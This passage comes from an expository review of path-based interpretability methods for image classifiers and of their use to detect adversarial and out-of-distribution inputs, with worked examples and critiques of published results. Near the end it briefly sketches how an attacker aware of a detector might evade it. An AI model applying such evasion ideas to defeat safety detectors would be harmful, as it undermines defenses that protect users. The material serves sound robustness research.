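The search works forward from the first layer, where it scores every neuron and keeps the best. It then scores each neuron in the second layer together with the one already chosen, and so on through the remaining layers. A base-size model has 12 layers with 3,072 of these neurons each, so the search scores 36,864 candidates instead of about 10⁴² possible chains. However, it never revisits an earlier choice, so it may miss the best chain.

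To score a set of neurons, the method lowers them all to zero and raises them together to their actual activations in 20 steps. At each step it measures how quickly the probability of the image's label responds to each neuron. If aₙ is the activation of the chosen neuron in layer n and F is that probability, the joint attribution score is

(Σ aₙ) × ∫₀¹ Σ ∂F(αa₁, …, αa_N)/∂aₗ dα

where the second sum runs over the same neurons. The formula resembles integrated gradients, a standard way to divide a change in output among its causes, but it multiplies every activation by every neuron's gradient. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3 and a constant gradient of 0.1, and another has an activation of 0 and a gradient of 0.2. Raising both from zero changes the output by 0.3, but the score is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. A neuron that was off can therefore improve the score. In one model the paths scored 1.0086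 on average, more than any probability can change.

The interventions are better evidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues set the chosen neurons to zero and measured the change in accuracy, then did the same with the most active neuron in each layer:

| Model | Neuron path removed | Most active neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | −2.40% | +0.07% |
| ViT-B-32 | −3.81% | −0.15% |
| ViT-L-32 | −5.28% | +0.16% |
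| MAE-B-16 | −26.50% | −2.80% |

The search clearly finds more influential neurons than activation alone does. But the first three models lost little accuracy without the supposedly most important paths, so they must have had other ways to reach most of their answers.

The score uses the correct label, so for a misclassified image, the search finds neurons that supported the right answer, not the ones that produced the wrong one. The effective path starts from the predicted class, so for the same image it traces the wrong answer.

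### Speed and size

Qiu and colleagues timed their method against learned gates. The times are seconds per image:

| Network | Effective path, all layers | Effective path, last layers only | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.43 | 0.43 | 106.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.3 | 0.83 | 406.3 |

For a thousand images in AlexNet, extracting the effective path takes 24 minutes instead of 30 hours. In ResNet-50 it is only about six times as fast, presumably because there are many more connections to sort. Tracing only the last few layers saves most of the time, and the earlier layers added little to the detection of adversarial images. AEVis computes its datapaths in advance because they usually take a few minutes to extract.

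To measure sparsity, Qiu and colleagues merged the effective paths of all the training images at θ = 0.5 and counted the connections:

| Network | Share of connections in the merged path |
|---|---|
| LeNet (a small digit classifier) | 13.8% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| AlexNet | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% |
| Inception-v4 | 41.7% |

Merging can only add connections, so a single image's path is no larger than this and probably much smaller. The gate method had produced similarly sparse paths, but for individual images.

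The size of a path depends heavily on θ. Paths at θ = 0.3 are about a tenth of the size of those at θ = 1. Qiu and colleagues chose 0.5 because it saved time and storage without making adversarial images harder to detect. That is a sensible way to tune a detector, but it doesn't show that 0.5 separates important connections from unimportant ones. When they switched off parts of the merged path, accuracy fell immediately, so the network needs at least some of those connections, though it may also need others outside the path.

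### Preserving the answer by a different route

When we remove units from a network, the remaining ones may start to behave differently. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) argues that a path chosen only because it preserves the output may therefore be one the network never used.

For example, suppose two units, a and b, feed two others, u = ReLU(a − b) and v = ReLU(b), and the output is u + v/2.

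| | a | b | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| With b removed | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In the original run, the whole output comes from b through v. Removing b switches v off, but it also switches u on, and the output stays at 3. The datapath objective doesn't distinguish {a, u} from {b, v}, because the two sets are the same size and preserve the output equally well, even though only {b, v} produced the output in the original run.

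Khakzar and colleagues call a unit like u "dead" because its activation in the original run is zero. To show how severe the problem can be, they wrote a pruning algorithm designed to fail. At each step it estimates how much every unit matters and removes the least important one that is still on, but it never removes a dead unit. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs until only 10% of the units were left. About 69% of the remaining units had been dead in the original run.

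They also tested learned gates, which Wang, Su and colleagues had used to remove about 87% of VGG-16 without changing the prediction. When the gates started at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of the units in the top tenth had been dead in the original run. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the paths differed much more from the original run.

The 69% comes from an algorithm built to exploit the objective, so it shows what the objective permits. The 8% is a fairer measure of the published method, and it isn't terrible. But if the objective picked out the right path, the starting values wouldn't matter so much. Part of the method's success seems to come from starting with the original network and staying close to it.

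As an alternative, Khakzar and colleagues rank units by their contribution to the output in the original run. The simpler of their two measures is

|a × ∂y/∂a|

the activation times the rate at which the output responds to it. The other, based on integrated gradients, averages that rate while raising the activations from zero in 50 steps. Both are cheap, and both give a dead unit a contribution of exactly zero. In the example, b gets 6 × 0.5 = 3 and a gets nothing, which correctly identifies the route.

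The simpler measure is supposed to estimate the effect of removing a unit, but here its estimate is wrong. Removing b changes nothing because u takes over. If we called a unit critical only when its removal changed the answer, we would miss b, which produced the answer. Real networks compensate in this way too. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on language models in which other components often compensate when one is switched off.

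Khakzar and colleagues also checked what their paths contain by restricting the network to 2% of its units and generating an image that maximized the output. For a photograph of figs, the paths chosen by contribution produced an image of the figs, while those chosen to preserve the output produced something like noise, except when the gates had started at 1. These are only a few examples, but they fit the results on dead units.

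The effective path also passes the test of dead units, because it uses contributions from the original run and never selects a zero. The neuron paths in vision transformers may fail it, because a neuron that was off can improve the joint score. A unit that is on still may not be critical, and whether it is can depend as much on the choice of output as on the choice of method. In the two-unit network, h₂ is on, and the measure above gives 3 for h₂ and 2 for h₁ when the output is the left score. When the output is the probability of "left", the measure gives zero for h₂ and about 0.3 for h₁.

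### When several paths would do

Even within one run, an image can have several equally good datapaths. Cao and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and extracted two datapaths for one picture of a deer. The two scored almost equally well on the objective, and each included a different feature map that responded to a deer's head.

Neither answer is exactly wrong, but a search for the smallest set doesn't need to keep both feature maps if one is enough. This is a serious problem for finding errors by looking for unusual paths, because two pictures could activate the same units and still get different paths if the search kept one deer detector for the first picture and another for the second.

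Cao and colleagues penalise the distance between datapaths to encourage them to share feature maps. They first tried to extract the datapaths of several images together, but found it hard to preserve all the predictions, so they now extract one at a time and encourage each to resemble the earlier ones. The penalty doesn't show which of two equivalent units the network relied on, and the first datapath still involves an arbitrary choice.

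They also had no correct datapaths to check their results against, so they counted how often, over the last eight layers, the datapath of an adversarial image moved steadily away from that of the original image and towards that of an image from the wrong class. In a test with 100 classes, they compared each adversarial image with the most similar image from the wrong class. Their method found this pattern in about 4% of cases, compared with 1% for learned gates. That is an improvement, but the test scores a method on how often it finds the pattern its designers expected, and their method still rarely found it.

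The effective path has a milder form of the same problem. If a unit of value 10 receives two contributions of 5, the rule keeps only one of them at θ = 0.5 but both at θ = 0.8. A higher θ makes the path less arbitrary but larger. Ranking units by contribution avoids most of this problem, because interchangeable units get the same score. The cut-off can separate them only if it falls between them.

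Vision transformers appear to have many spare neurons. Wang, Liu and colleagues found the neurons that appeared most often in the paths of each class, kept a handful of them in each layer, and set a random share of the others to zero. Accuracy on new images held up well, and it was highest when they kept just five neurons per layer. They concluded that most neurons are redundant or even harmful. I would be more cautious about that conclusion

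 if, as their description suggests, they ran each new image with the neurons of its own class, because that selection would already hint at the answer.

### Contributions that cancel

Most of these methods handle negative contributions poorly. The effective path leaves them out. Learned gates and datapaths account for them when comparing outputs, but the resulting list of units doesn't show which ones contributed negatively. The simpler measure of Khakzar and colleagues drops the sign of each contribution.

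Liu, Ganguli and colleagues keep the signs and calculate a contribution for every complete path from input to output. They start from a baseline input, such as all zeros, and move in a straight line to the actual input. Along the way, they multiply together the rates at which each unit on the path responds to the one before it. For a path through units A₀, A₁ and so on up to the output A_L, the contribution is

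C = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_{L−1}) × … × (∂A₁/∂A₀) × (∂A₀/∂α) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The contributions of all the paths add up exactly to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Adding up only the paths through one unit gives that unit's net contribution.

For the picture (2, 1), each contribution is simply the input times the two weights along the path:

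| Path | To left score | To right score | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| x₂ → h₁ | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| x₁ → h₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ → h₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Only the last column explains the answer well. The left half of the picture counts toward "left" through h₁, the right half counts against it, and total brightness has no effect.

Cancellation can also occur among the paths from a single neuron. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues picked out a neuron in a digit classifier that was active on images of 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. Many of the 16,384 paths from the neuron to that score were strong, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. Judged only by its net contribution, the neuron would seem idle. The researchers chose it because it behaved this way, so the example doesn't show how common such cases are.

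The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so listing them all is usually impossible. Their algorithm finds the strongest ones by grouping paths that begin the same way. It calculates an upper limit on path strength for each group and explores the group with the highest limit first. Once a complete path beats every remaining limit, it must be the strongest one left. This worked on a laptop for a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths. The ranking ignores signs, so the list also includes strong negative paths, with their signs kept.

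Even a complete set of signed paths can leave out the reason for a mistake. For the picture (2, 1.8), which the two-unit network wrongly labels "right", the paths contribute 6 and −5.4 to the left score minus the right score. These add up to 0.6 in favour of "left", the correct answer. The network answers "right" because a bias of 1 towards "right" outweighs this sum, and that bias belongs to no path because it is already present at the baseline.

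## Class paths, and how adversarial images depart from them

To judge whether an image's path is unusual, Qiu and colleagues first build a class path for each class to compare it with. They merge the effective paths of all the training images in the class that the network labels correctly. If three such pictures of a 7 have the paths {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e}, the class path for 7 is {a, b, c, d, e}.

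A class path therefore includes rare connections as well as typical ones. All three pictures use connection a and only one uses e, but the class path treats the two connections the same. A new picture with the path {c, d, e} would lie entirely inside it, although no training picture combined those connections. Adding training pictures can enlarge the class path but never shrink it, and tracing them takes time. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method took 24 seconds per image in a 44-layer ResNet. At that rate, tracing the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about two weeks.

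### Do classes have paths of their own?

To compare two class paths, Qiu and colleagues count the connections that are in both and divide by the number that are in at least one. This is the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap is 1 for identical paths and 0 for paths with nothing in common. In LeNet, the small digit classifier, the class paths of two digits overlap by about 0.5 on average. The 1 is the most distinctive digit, with an average overlap of about 0.35, and the 5 and the 8 overlap most, at 0.6. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the shapes of the digits.

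If two paths are the same size, an overlap of 0.5 means that each shares two-thirds of its connections with the other, and 0.6 means three-quarters. These overlaps are far larger than chance would produce, since all the digits' paths together contain only 13.8% of LeNet's connections, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.07. The digits evidently share a core of connections and also use some of their own.

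It is harder to say whether 0.5 is low. Two class paths built from different pictures of the same digit would also overlap by less than 1, because each picture can add connections that no other picture used. An overlap of 0.5 between digits would show a large difference if paths built from two halves of the 7s overlapped by 0.9, but it would mean very little if they overlapped by 0.55. Qiu and colleagues don't report this same-digit comparison.

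The pattern of overlaps is more convincing than their size. Qiu and colleagues took 15 classes from CIFAR-100, five each of vehicles, outdoor scenes and flowers. Class paths overlapped more within these groups than between them, although the method had no information about the groups. Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that similar classes have similar neuron paths in vision transformers. Their method picks one neuron per layer and uses a different score, so the two results don't depend on the same extraction rule.

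Qiu and colleagues also merged the class paths of ResNet-50 one by one. The merged path grew quickly for about the first 50 ImageNet classes and more slowly after that, which they connect with ImageNet's roughly 100 basic categories. This result is weaker, because when any overlapping sets are combined, the total grows more slowly as more are added, whether or not the sets fall into categories.

Gebhart and colleagues approached the question from the other direction, by asking whether one can tell an image's class from its graph. They trained a simple classifier on the strongest structures in the activation graphs of small networks:

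| Network and data | Accuracy from the graph | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, MNIST | 89.3% | 97.6% |
| Sigmoid, MNIST | 89.1% | 88.8% |
| ReLU, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| Sigmoid, Fashion-MNIST | 80.0% | 80.2% |

A sigmoid unit squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1 instead of cutting off negative values. The graphs clearly differ by class, though they include the edges into the output layer, which makes the task easier. The graph for the digit 1 was again mostly unlike those for the other digits. Gebhart and colleagues also found that the graphs within a class were less alike than the images themselves, so a class seems to have a family of related paths rather than a single path.

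### Scoring one image against a class path

The Jaccard overlap is no use for comparing one image with a class, because the class path is so much larger. An image whose 100 connections all lie inside a class path of 10,000 would score only 0.01. Qiu and colleagues therefore divide by the size of the image's own path:

path similarity = |S ∩ C| / |S|

Here S is the image's path and C is the class path of the network's predicted label. A path similarity of 0.9 means 90% of the connections in the image's path are also in that class path.

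They then repeat the calculation for the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score, by tracing the image's path back from that class and comparing it with the class path. A successful attack tends to lower the similarity for the top-scoring class and raise it for the runner-up.

When an attacker alters an image of a 4 so that the network answers 9, the image still shows a 4, and most of the activity in the network still comes from the strokes of the 4. Tracing back from the 9 collects the contributions that raised its score, which come from both those strokes and the attacker's small changes. Ordinary 9s don't use all of the same connections, so the path similarity for the 9 falls. The 4 has often dropped only to second place, and tracing back from it finds much the same connections as in an unaltered 4, so the runner-up's similarity is high. An ordinary 9 also has a runner-up, but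 the image doesn't show that digit, so the runner-up's path fits less well.

Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Picture | Similarity for the label | Similarity for the runner-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 9 | 20 of 20 connections, 1.00 | 16 of 20, 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 altered to be labelled 9 | 15 of 20, 0.75 | 19 of 20, 0.95 | −0.20 |

In deeper networks, Qiu and colleagues calculate both similarities separately for each layer. If J₁(l) is the label's similarity at layer l and J₂(l) is the runner-up's, their detector computes

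joint similarity = Σ w(l) J₁(l) − Σ v(l) J₂(l)

and flags the image if the result is too low. The weights w and v can't be negative. The researchers fit them on a tenth of their adversarial images, mixed from all the attacks, and test the detector on the rest.

The score depends on the difference between two class paths, so attacks that turn one digit into a similar one should be harder to catch. For example, much of the path of a 5 already lies inside the class path for 8. Qiu and colleagues don't break down their results by how similar the two digits are.

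### What path similarity caught

In LeNet, nearly all ordinary test images had a path similarity of 1, and most adversarial images had less. In AlexNet, all the attacks lowered the similarity in almost the same pattern, with the largest drop where the convolutional layers meet the fully connected ones. In ResNet-50, the largest drop came in the last several layers. The detection results were:

| Network | Inputs to detect | AUROC |
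|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | untargeted attacks | 92–95% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | untargeted attacks | 85–86% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | untargeted attacks | 88–89% |
| AlexNet | a targeted attack | 94% |
| AlexNet | a digital patch at half the image's scale | 90% |
| AlexNet | random images | 91% |

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The Basic Iterative Method, an untargeted attack, was harder to detect on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 82%. It changes every pixel a little at a time, and Qiu and colleagues say this makes the runner-up's path behave somewhat differently. LeNet's detector also caught about 94% of random images.

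These results are good but not decisive. An AUROC of 86% means that, given one adversarial and one ordinary image, the detector rates the ordinary one as more suspicious about one time in seven. It also did best on the images that had changed most. It detected targeted attacks, which need larger changes, more easily than untargeted ones, and larger patches more easily than smaller ones.

Qiu and colleagues compared their detector with several built on the learned gates of Wang, Su and colleagues. Theirs was better against most attacks, though not against patches or random images. This was true even when it used a simple weighted sum and the gate-based detector used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. In AlexNet, the weighted sum needed only about 100 training images. It also worked on attacks that weren't in those images, whereas the equivalent gate-based detector improved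 abruptly on targeted attacks once its training set included them.

Zhao and colleagues later tested path similarity on five networks against five attacks each, apparently using the code of DeepDataProfiler, the profile-graph tool. The AUROC ranged from 73% to 99%, with a median of 92%. The lowest value was for the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), one of the simplest attacks, on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

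### Where an altered image changes course

Path similarity shows that adversarial images differ from ordinary ones with the same label, but not how the network comes to mislabel them. To examine this in one case, Cao and colleagues used AEVis to compare the datapaths of a panda image, the same image after an attack that made the network classify it as a monkey, and an ordinary monkey image.

The two panda datapaths begin to diverge at a layer where one feature map normally detects the outline of the panda's ear. In the altered picture, it doesn't detect the outline, so a feature map in a later layer doesn't detect the ear. At that later layer, the altered panda's datapath starts to merge with the monkey's. The researchers attribute the wrong answer to both the missed ear and a false detection of a monkey's face. This explanation is plausible but may not be typical, since their larger test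 rarely found a steady move from one datapath to the other.

Gebhart and colleagues compared whole graphs instead, using persistent homology, a method from topology that describes a shape at every scale. They start with no edges and add those of the activation graph one by one, from heaviest to lightest. An edge that touches none of the others starts a new piece. An edge that links two pieces merges them, which ends the piece that started later. The lifetime of a piece is the weight at which it started minus the weight at which it ended. If edges of weight 9 and 7 lie in different parts of the network until an edge of weight 4 joins them, the second piece has a lifetime of 7 − 4 = 3, and the first continues. A long lifetime therefore means that a group of strong connections has only weak links to any older group. Plotting the starting and ending weights of every piece gives a persistence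 diagram. The diagram doesn't show which units were involved, so the researchers also keep the pieces themselves, called persistent subgraphs. Persistent homology can also count loops and higher-dimensional holes, but Gebhart and Schrater found that loops added little to the detection of adversarial images.

Gebhart and colleagues used this method to test whether attacks work by activating the structures that belong to the wrong class. They listed the edges that were in the persistent subgraphs of an adversarial image but not in those of the original, then looked for them in ordinary images. The new edges weren't specific to any class, though they would have appeared mainly in ordinary images of the wrong class if attacks worked this way. Gebhart and colleagues concluded that the attacker's changes travel along the structures that the original image already activates and alter the flow in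 later layers.

They also trained a classifier on the graphs of unaltered images and used it to guess the true class of 2,000 adversarial images. It guessed correctly for 70% to 83% of them, depending on the network and dataset, although the networks had misclassified them all. These results may overstate how much information about the true class remains in an adversarial image's graph. As the researchers describe the experiment, the training graphs could have included those of the unaltered originals. If so, the classifier only had to match each adversarial image with a near copy.

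These findings seem to conflict. Qiu and colleagues describe adversarial images as using connections that are normally inactive, Gebhart and colleagues found no trace of the wrong class in the new connections, and Cao and colleagues found a monkey's face. Depth probably explains much of the difference. The early layers can represent an altered panda image as a panda while the late layers represent it as a monkey. Comparisons of whole graphs may mostly reflect the early layers, because convolutional layers generally had heavier edges than fully connected ones in Gebhart and Schrater's network. The drop in path similarity was largest in the middle of AlexNet and near the end of ResNet-50.

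### Following the class from layer to layer

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this change directly in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* They trained a 20-layer and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and divided each into blocks of a few layers. For every class and every block, they averaged the activations of the training images to get a class centre. The sequence of centres is the class's "layer-wise feature path". This path doesn't include connections, so it is closer to the cluster paths of Kroeger and Bindschaedler than to an effective path.

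The detector scores a new image against each class at each block. The score is the cosine similarity between the image's activations and the class centre, which is 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other. The detector then averages each class's scores along that class's path and flags the image if the highest average is below a threshold.

An attack lowers the highest average because the image changes sides on the way through. These numbers are invented:

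| Picture | Compared with | Early | Middle | Late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | cat path | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Cat altered to be labelled "dog" | cat path | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Cat altered to be labelled "dog" | dog path | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The altered cat matches the cat path at the start and the dog path at the end, but neither path all the way through. In their detector, Sun and colleagues leave out the final blocks if the images cluster very tightly there, because the similarities are then too high to compare. With a threshold of about 0.69, they caught 80% of adversarial images in ResNet-20 and report 83% accuracy in ResNet-18.

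They then tried to recover the right answer. For each flagged image, blocks 2, 3 and 4 vote for the class with the nearest centre:

| Method | ResNet-20: ordinary / adversarial accuracy | ResNet-18: ordinary / adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.0% / 4.9% | 92.2% / 4.9% |
| Adversarial training | 77.6% / 52.9% | 78.5% / 50.7% |
| Layer-wise feature paths | 82.8% / 44.2% | 80.0% / 46.1% |

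Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains the network on attacked images. The vote does nearly as well without retraining. This result fits the idea that the early blocks still contain some information about the true class after the final layer has lost it. But the vote makes the network less accurate on ordinary images, because the detector sometimes flags them and the early blocks are less accurate than the full network.

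Sun and colleagues used adversarial images to tune their method, so their claim that it uses no prior information about attacks isn't quite right. They set the threshold by separating ordinary images from adversarial ones, and they chose the three blocks because those were the most accurate on adversarial images. They seem to have used the same test images for these choices as for the results, and all the adversarial images came from one kind of attack.

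### Detectors without a class path

A detector can use the activation graph without checking whether an image stayed on its class's path. Gebhart and Schrater tried four detectors on the same MNIST network. They kept the heaviest 1% of edges in each layer, computed the persistent subgraphs and discarded the pieces with short lifetimes. Each test used 450 ordinary digits and 450 adversarial ones, made by altering 50 digits to look like each of the nine other classes. In one set the attack aimed only for the wrong label, and in the other it aimed for a confident mistake. These are the best accuracies for each detector:

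| What makes an image suspicious | Ordinary attack | Confident attack |
|---|---|---|
| Its subgraphs match another class better than the predicted one | 86.4% | 92.5% |
| Its subgraphs match all classes unusually well | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| The average weight of its edges is unusual | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Its subgraphs contain unusually many edges | 96.9% | 98.4% |

The first detector comes closest to testing whether an image left its class's path. It ranks units by how often they appear in the class's subgraphs instead of merging everything, so its path is more typical of the class than the one Qiu and colleagues use. However, it performed worst, while the best detector ignores the class and only counts edges. Adversarial images produced more long-lived pieces than ordinary ones, as if the attack had strengthened several structures at once. Gebhart and colleagues later saw the same tendency in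 other networks, where 80% to 100% of adversarial images had more edges in their subgraphs than the originals.

The counting detector's accuracy depends heavily on the lifetime cut-off. When Gebhart and Schrater lowered the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.05, accuracy on the ordinary attack fell from 96.9% to 81.6%. The accuracy of the second detector in the table fell from 88.5% to 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. They compared the cut-offs on the same images they used for the final results, so the best figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

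Zhao and colleagues let a search decide which units to watch. Their method, ADCP, looks for chains of one unit per layer, where a whole feature map counts as one unit and its activation is the average over all positions. For each class, the search goes as follows:

1. Pick a random unit in every layer.
2. Record the activations of these units for all the training images in the class, and fit a boundary around them that encloses most of the images as tightly as possible.
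3. Set a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, and count how many anomalous images it rejects.
4. Replace the unit in one randomly chosen layer with another and repeat the test. Keep the new chain if it rejects more anomalous images, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Stop after 5,000 replacements.

Running this 21 times gives 21 chains per class, which vote on each new image. In tests on five networks and five attacks, the AUROC was between 91% and 99.9%. The researchers report that ADCP was the best of the methods they compared in 11 of the 25 combinations and second-best in eight.

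The search does use examples of the attacks, and this matters. In one version, Zhao and colleagues gave it adversarial images from all five attacks, and in another only images from FGSM. These are the shares of adversarial images that each version caught in the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary images:

| Attack | Search used all five attacks | Search used FGSM only |
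|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| Projected Gradient Descent | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| Jacobian-based Saliency Map | 94.2% | 88.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 85.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepFool | 84.7% | 30.6% |

FGSM takes one fairly crude step, whereas Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. The chains that were good at detecting FGSM images missed most of the others. Zhao and colleagues say that the FGSM version generalises well, which is true on some of the other networks but clearly not on this one.

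Calling these chains "paths" is also something of an overstatement. The search uses activations but not the weights between one unit and the next, so two neighbours in a chain may have almost no influence on each other. ADCP shows that adversarial images produce unusual activations at well-chosen units, but not that information took an unusual route between them.

### How much does the full path add?

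When Qiu and colleagues shortened their paths, detection worked almost as well. In AlexNet, the last three layers were enough for every attack, and detecting random images took four. In ResNet-50, detection stopped improving within ten layers. Using fewer layers saves time, but it weakens the case for tracing the whole path, because a detector that works just as well without AlexNet's first five layers isn't really using a path from the pixels to the answer.

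Those last layers are also closest to the output scores. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change tends to leave the right and wrong labels with almost equal scores, which means low confidence. Path similarity for the label and the runner-up might then be a complicated way to detect that their scores are close. Qiu and colleagues compare their detector against learned gates but not against the confidence baseline, so their results can't show whether this is the case.

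Zhao and colleagues found one sign that path similarity does depend on confidence. They used it to try to detect fooling images, which are meaningless pictures evolved until a network labels them with high confidence. The AUROC was between 42% and 54%, about the same as guessing. They attribute this to the trace starting from the predicted class, so a network that is as confident as it would be about an ordinary image produces much the same path.

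Gebhart and Schrater's confident attack suggests the opposite. It aims for a wrong label whose score is 20 higher than any other, which softmax turns into a probability above 99.99999%. A detector based on low confidence would miss these images. Counting strong edges caught all 450 of them, with 14 false alarms among 450 ordinary digits. The graph must therefore contain signs of an attack that don't show up as low confidence, at least in one small digit classifier. But the confident attack also changed images about twice as much as the ordinary attack did, which probably made them easier to detect. Counting strong edges also doesn't measure departure from the class path.

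The earlier layers are useful too. Sun and colleagues detected about 80% of adversarial images in ResNet-20 without using its final blocks, where the answer forms. Early and late layers may contain much of the same evidence, so a detector that uses the late ones gains little from the rest.

Some methods also do well without looking inside the network. Feature squeezing simplifies an image, for example by reducing the number of shades, and checks whether the network's answer changes. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it beat ADCP against all five attacks on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 its AUROC was only 51% to 72%. Methods that use internal activations seem to work on a wider range of networks, though they don't always work better.

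### Attackers who know about the detector

All of these experiments used attacks designed to fool only the classifier. A real attacker may know that a detector is in use, and can then search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector classifies as normal. Many earlier detectors did well against fixed attacks but failed when attackers took the detector into account.

Path detectors have some obvious weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Qiu and colleagues' method relies partly on the true class being the runner-up, so an attacker could try to push that class down to third place. To evade the edge-counting detector, an attacker could add a penalty for extra strong edges to the attack. Neither change is certain to work, since an image that satisfies more conditions may need larger alterations, which could make it detectable in another way.

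Gebhart and Schrater wrote that they couldn't envision an attacker with full knowledge of the network doing much damage to their detectors, because the graphs depend so closely on features of the image, but they didn't try to build such an attack. Qiu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested several standard attacks. Such tests show that a detector can catch more than one kind of attack, but not whether it would withstand an attack designed to defeat it by someone who fully knows the network.

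## Inputs unlike the training data

Networks often give confident answers to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, such as a photograph of a house number shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Lacombe and colleagues used activation graphs to address this problem.

They illustrated the problem with "two moons", a toy dataset of points that form two interlocking crescents in a plane. They trained a network to tell which crescent a point belongs to, then coloured the whole plane by the network's confidence. Confidence was near 50% only in a thin band between the crescents. Almost everywhere else it was close to 100%, even far from any training point.

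The two-unit network was similarly overconfident about the picture (20, 10), which is far brighter than its training pictures. Other ReLU networks do this too. If an input keeps changing along a straight line, the units eventually stop switching on and off, and every score then changes at a constant rate. Unless the two leading scores change at the same rate, the gap between them keeps growing and softmax pushes the confidence towards 100%.

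Photographs can't go that far, because no pixel can be brighter than white. Networks can still be overconfident about them, because training only rewards a network for telling its own classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the aeroplane has features that distinguish cats from dogs.

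Lacombe and colleagues also coloured each point in the plane by how far its activation graphs were from the closest ones produced by training points with the same predicted label. This distance was larger farther from the crescents, including where the network gave one label a probability close to 1.

### From a graph to a score

Comparing every new input with every training input takes a lot of storage, so topological uncertainty compares it with an average for each class:

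1. In each layer's activation graph, go through the edges from heaviest to lightest. Keep an edge if it joins two separate pieces of the graph, and skip it if it would close a loop. The edges that remain form a maximum spanning tree.
2. Sort the weights of these edges from largest to smallest.
3. For each predicted label, average the training inputs' lists position by position: the largest weights together, then the second largest, and so on.
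4. Measure the distance between the new input's list and the average list for its predicted label.
5. Take the mean of these distances over the layers.

The graph of a layer that connects 784 units to 512 has 401,408 edges, but its tree has only 1,295. The weight of each tree edge is the weight at which two pieces of the graph merge, so the sorted list of these weights is a simple kind of persistence diagram.

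If the tree has N edges with weights wᵢ, and the class averages are mᵢ, the distance for one layer is

D = √[ (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − mᵢ)² ]

Suppose a layer's weights are (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and the class averages are (0.8, 0.5, 0.4). The differences are 0.1, 0 and −0.2, and their squares are 0.01, 0 and 0.04. The mean square is about 0.017, and the distance is its square root, about 0.13. If the network's only other layer had a distance of 0.05, the topological uncertainty would be the average of the two distances, about 0.09.

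The score easily catches the overbright picture that fooled the two-unit network's confidence:

| Picture | Tree weights, first layer | Tree weights, second layer | Confidence in "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 2 | 88% |
| (20, 10) | 20, 20, 10 | 30, 30, 20 | over 99.9999% |

If the picture (2, 1) stands in for the class average, the distances for (20, 10) are 15.6 and 24.4, and the topological uncertainty is 20. But the list leaves out which units the edges joined, so the mirror image (1, 2) also has the first-layer list 2, 2, 1, even though its brighter half is on the other side.

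Averaging distances over layers can also rank the same inputs differently for two networks that always give the same answers. The tenfold rescaling that left the two-unit network's answers unchanged would multiply the first layer's distance by ten but not change the second layer's, so the first layer would count for more in the average.

### How well it detected unfamiliar inputs

For photographs, Lacombe and colleagues trained a small network from a software tutorial on CIFAR-10, then showed it images from elsewhere. These are the AUROCs:

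| Unfamiliar images | Topological uncertainty | Confidence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.4% | 54.9% |
| Random pixels, bell-curve distribution | 88.2% | 27.2% |
| Random pixels, evenly distributed | 80.2% | 31.8% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 65.8% | 27.6% |
| DTD (photographed textures) | 57.3% | 32.6% |

Topological uncertainty did well on digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10's colour photographs, but was little better than guessing on textures. It beat confidence every time, but that isn't very impressive because the baseline was so weak. An AUROC below 50% means that the network was usually more confident about the unfamiliar images than about images like its training data. Treating high confidence as suspicious would have given 72% on house numbers and 67% on textures, both better than topological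 uncertainty. Nobody could know in advance to reverse the detector, but a baseline this far below 50% reflects the network more than the value of graphs.

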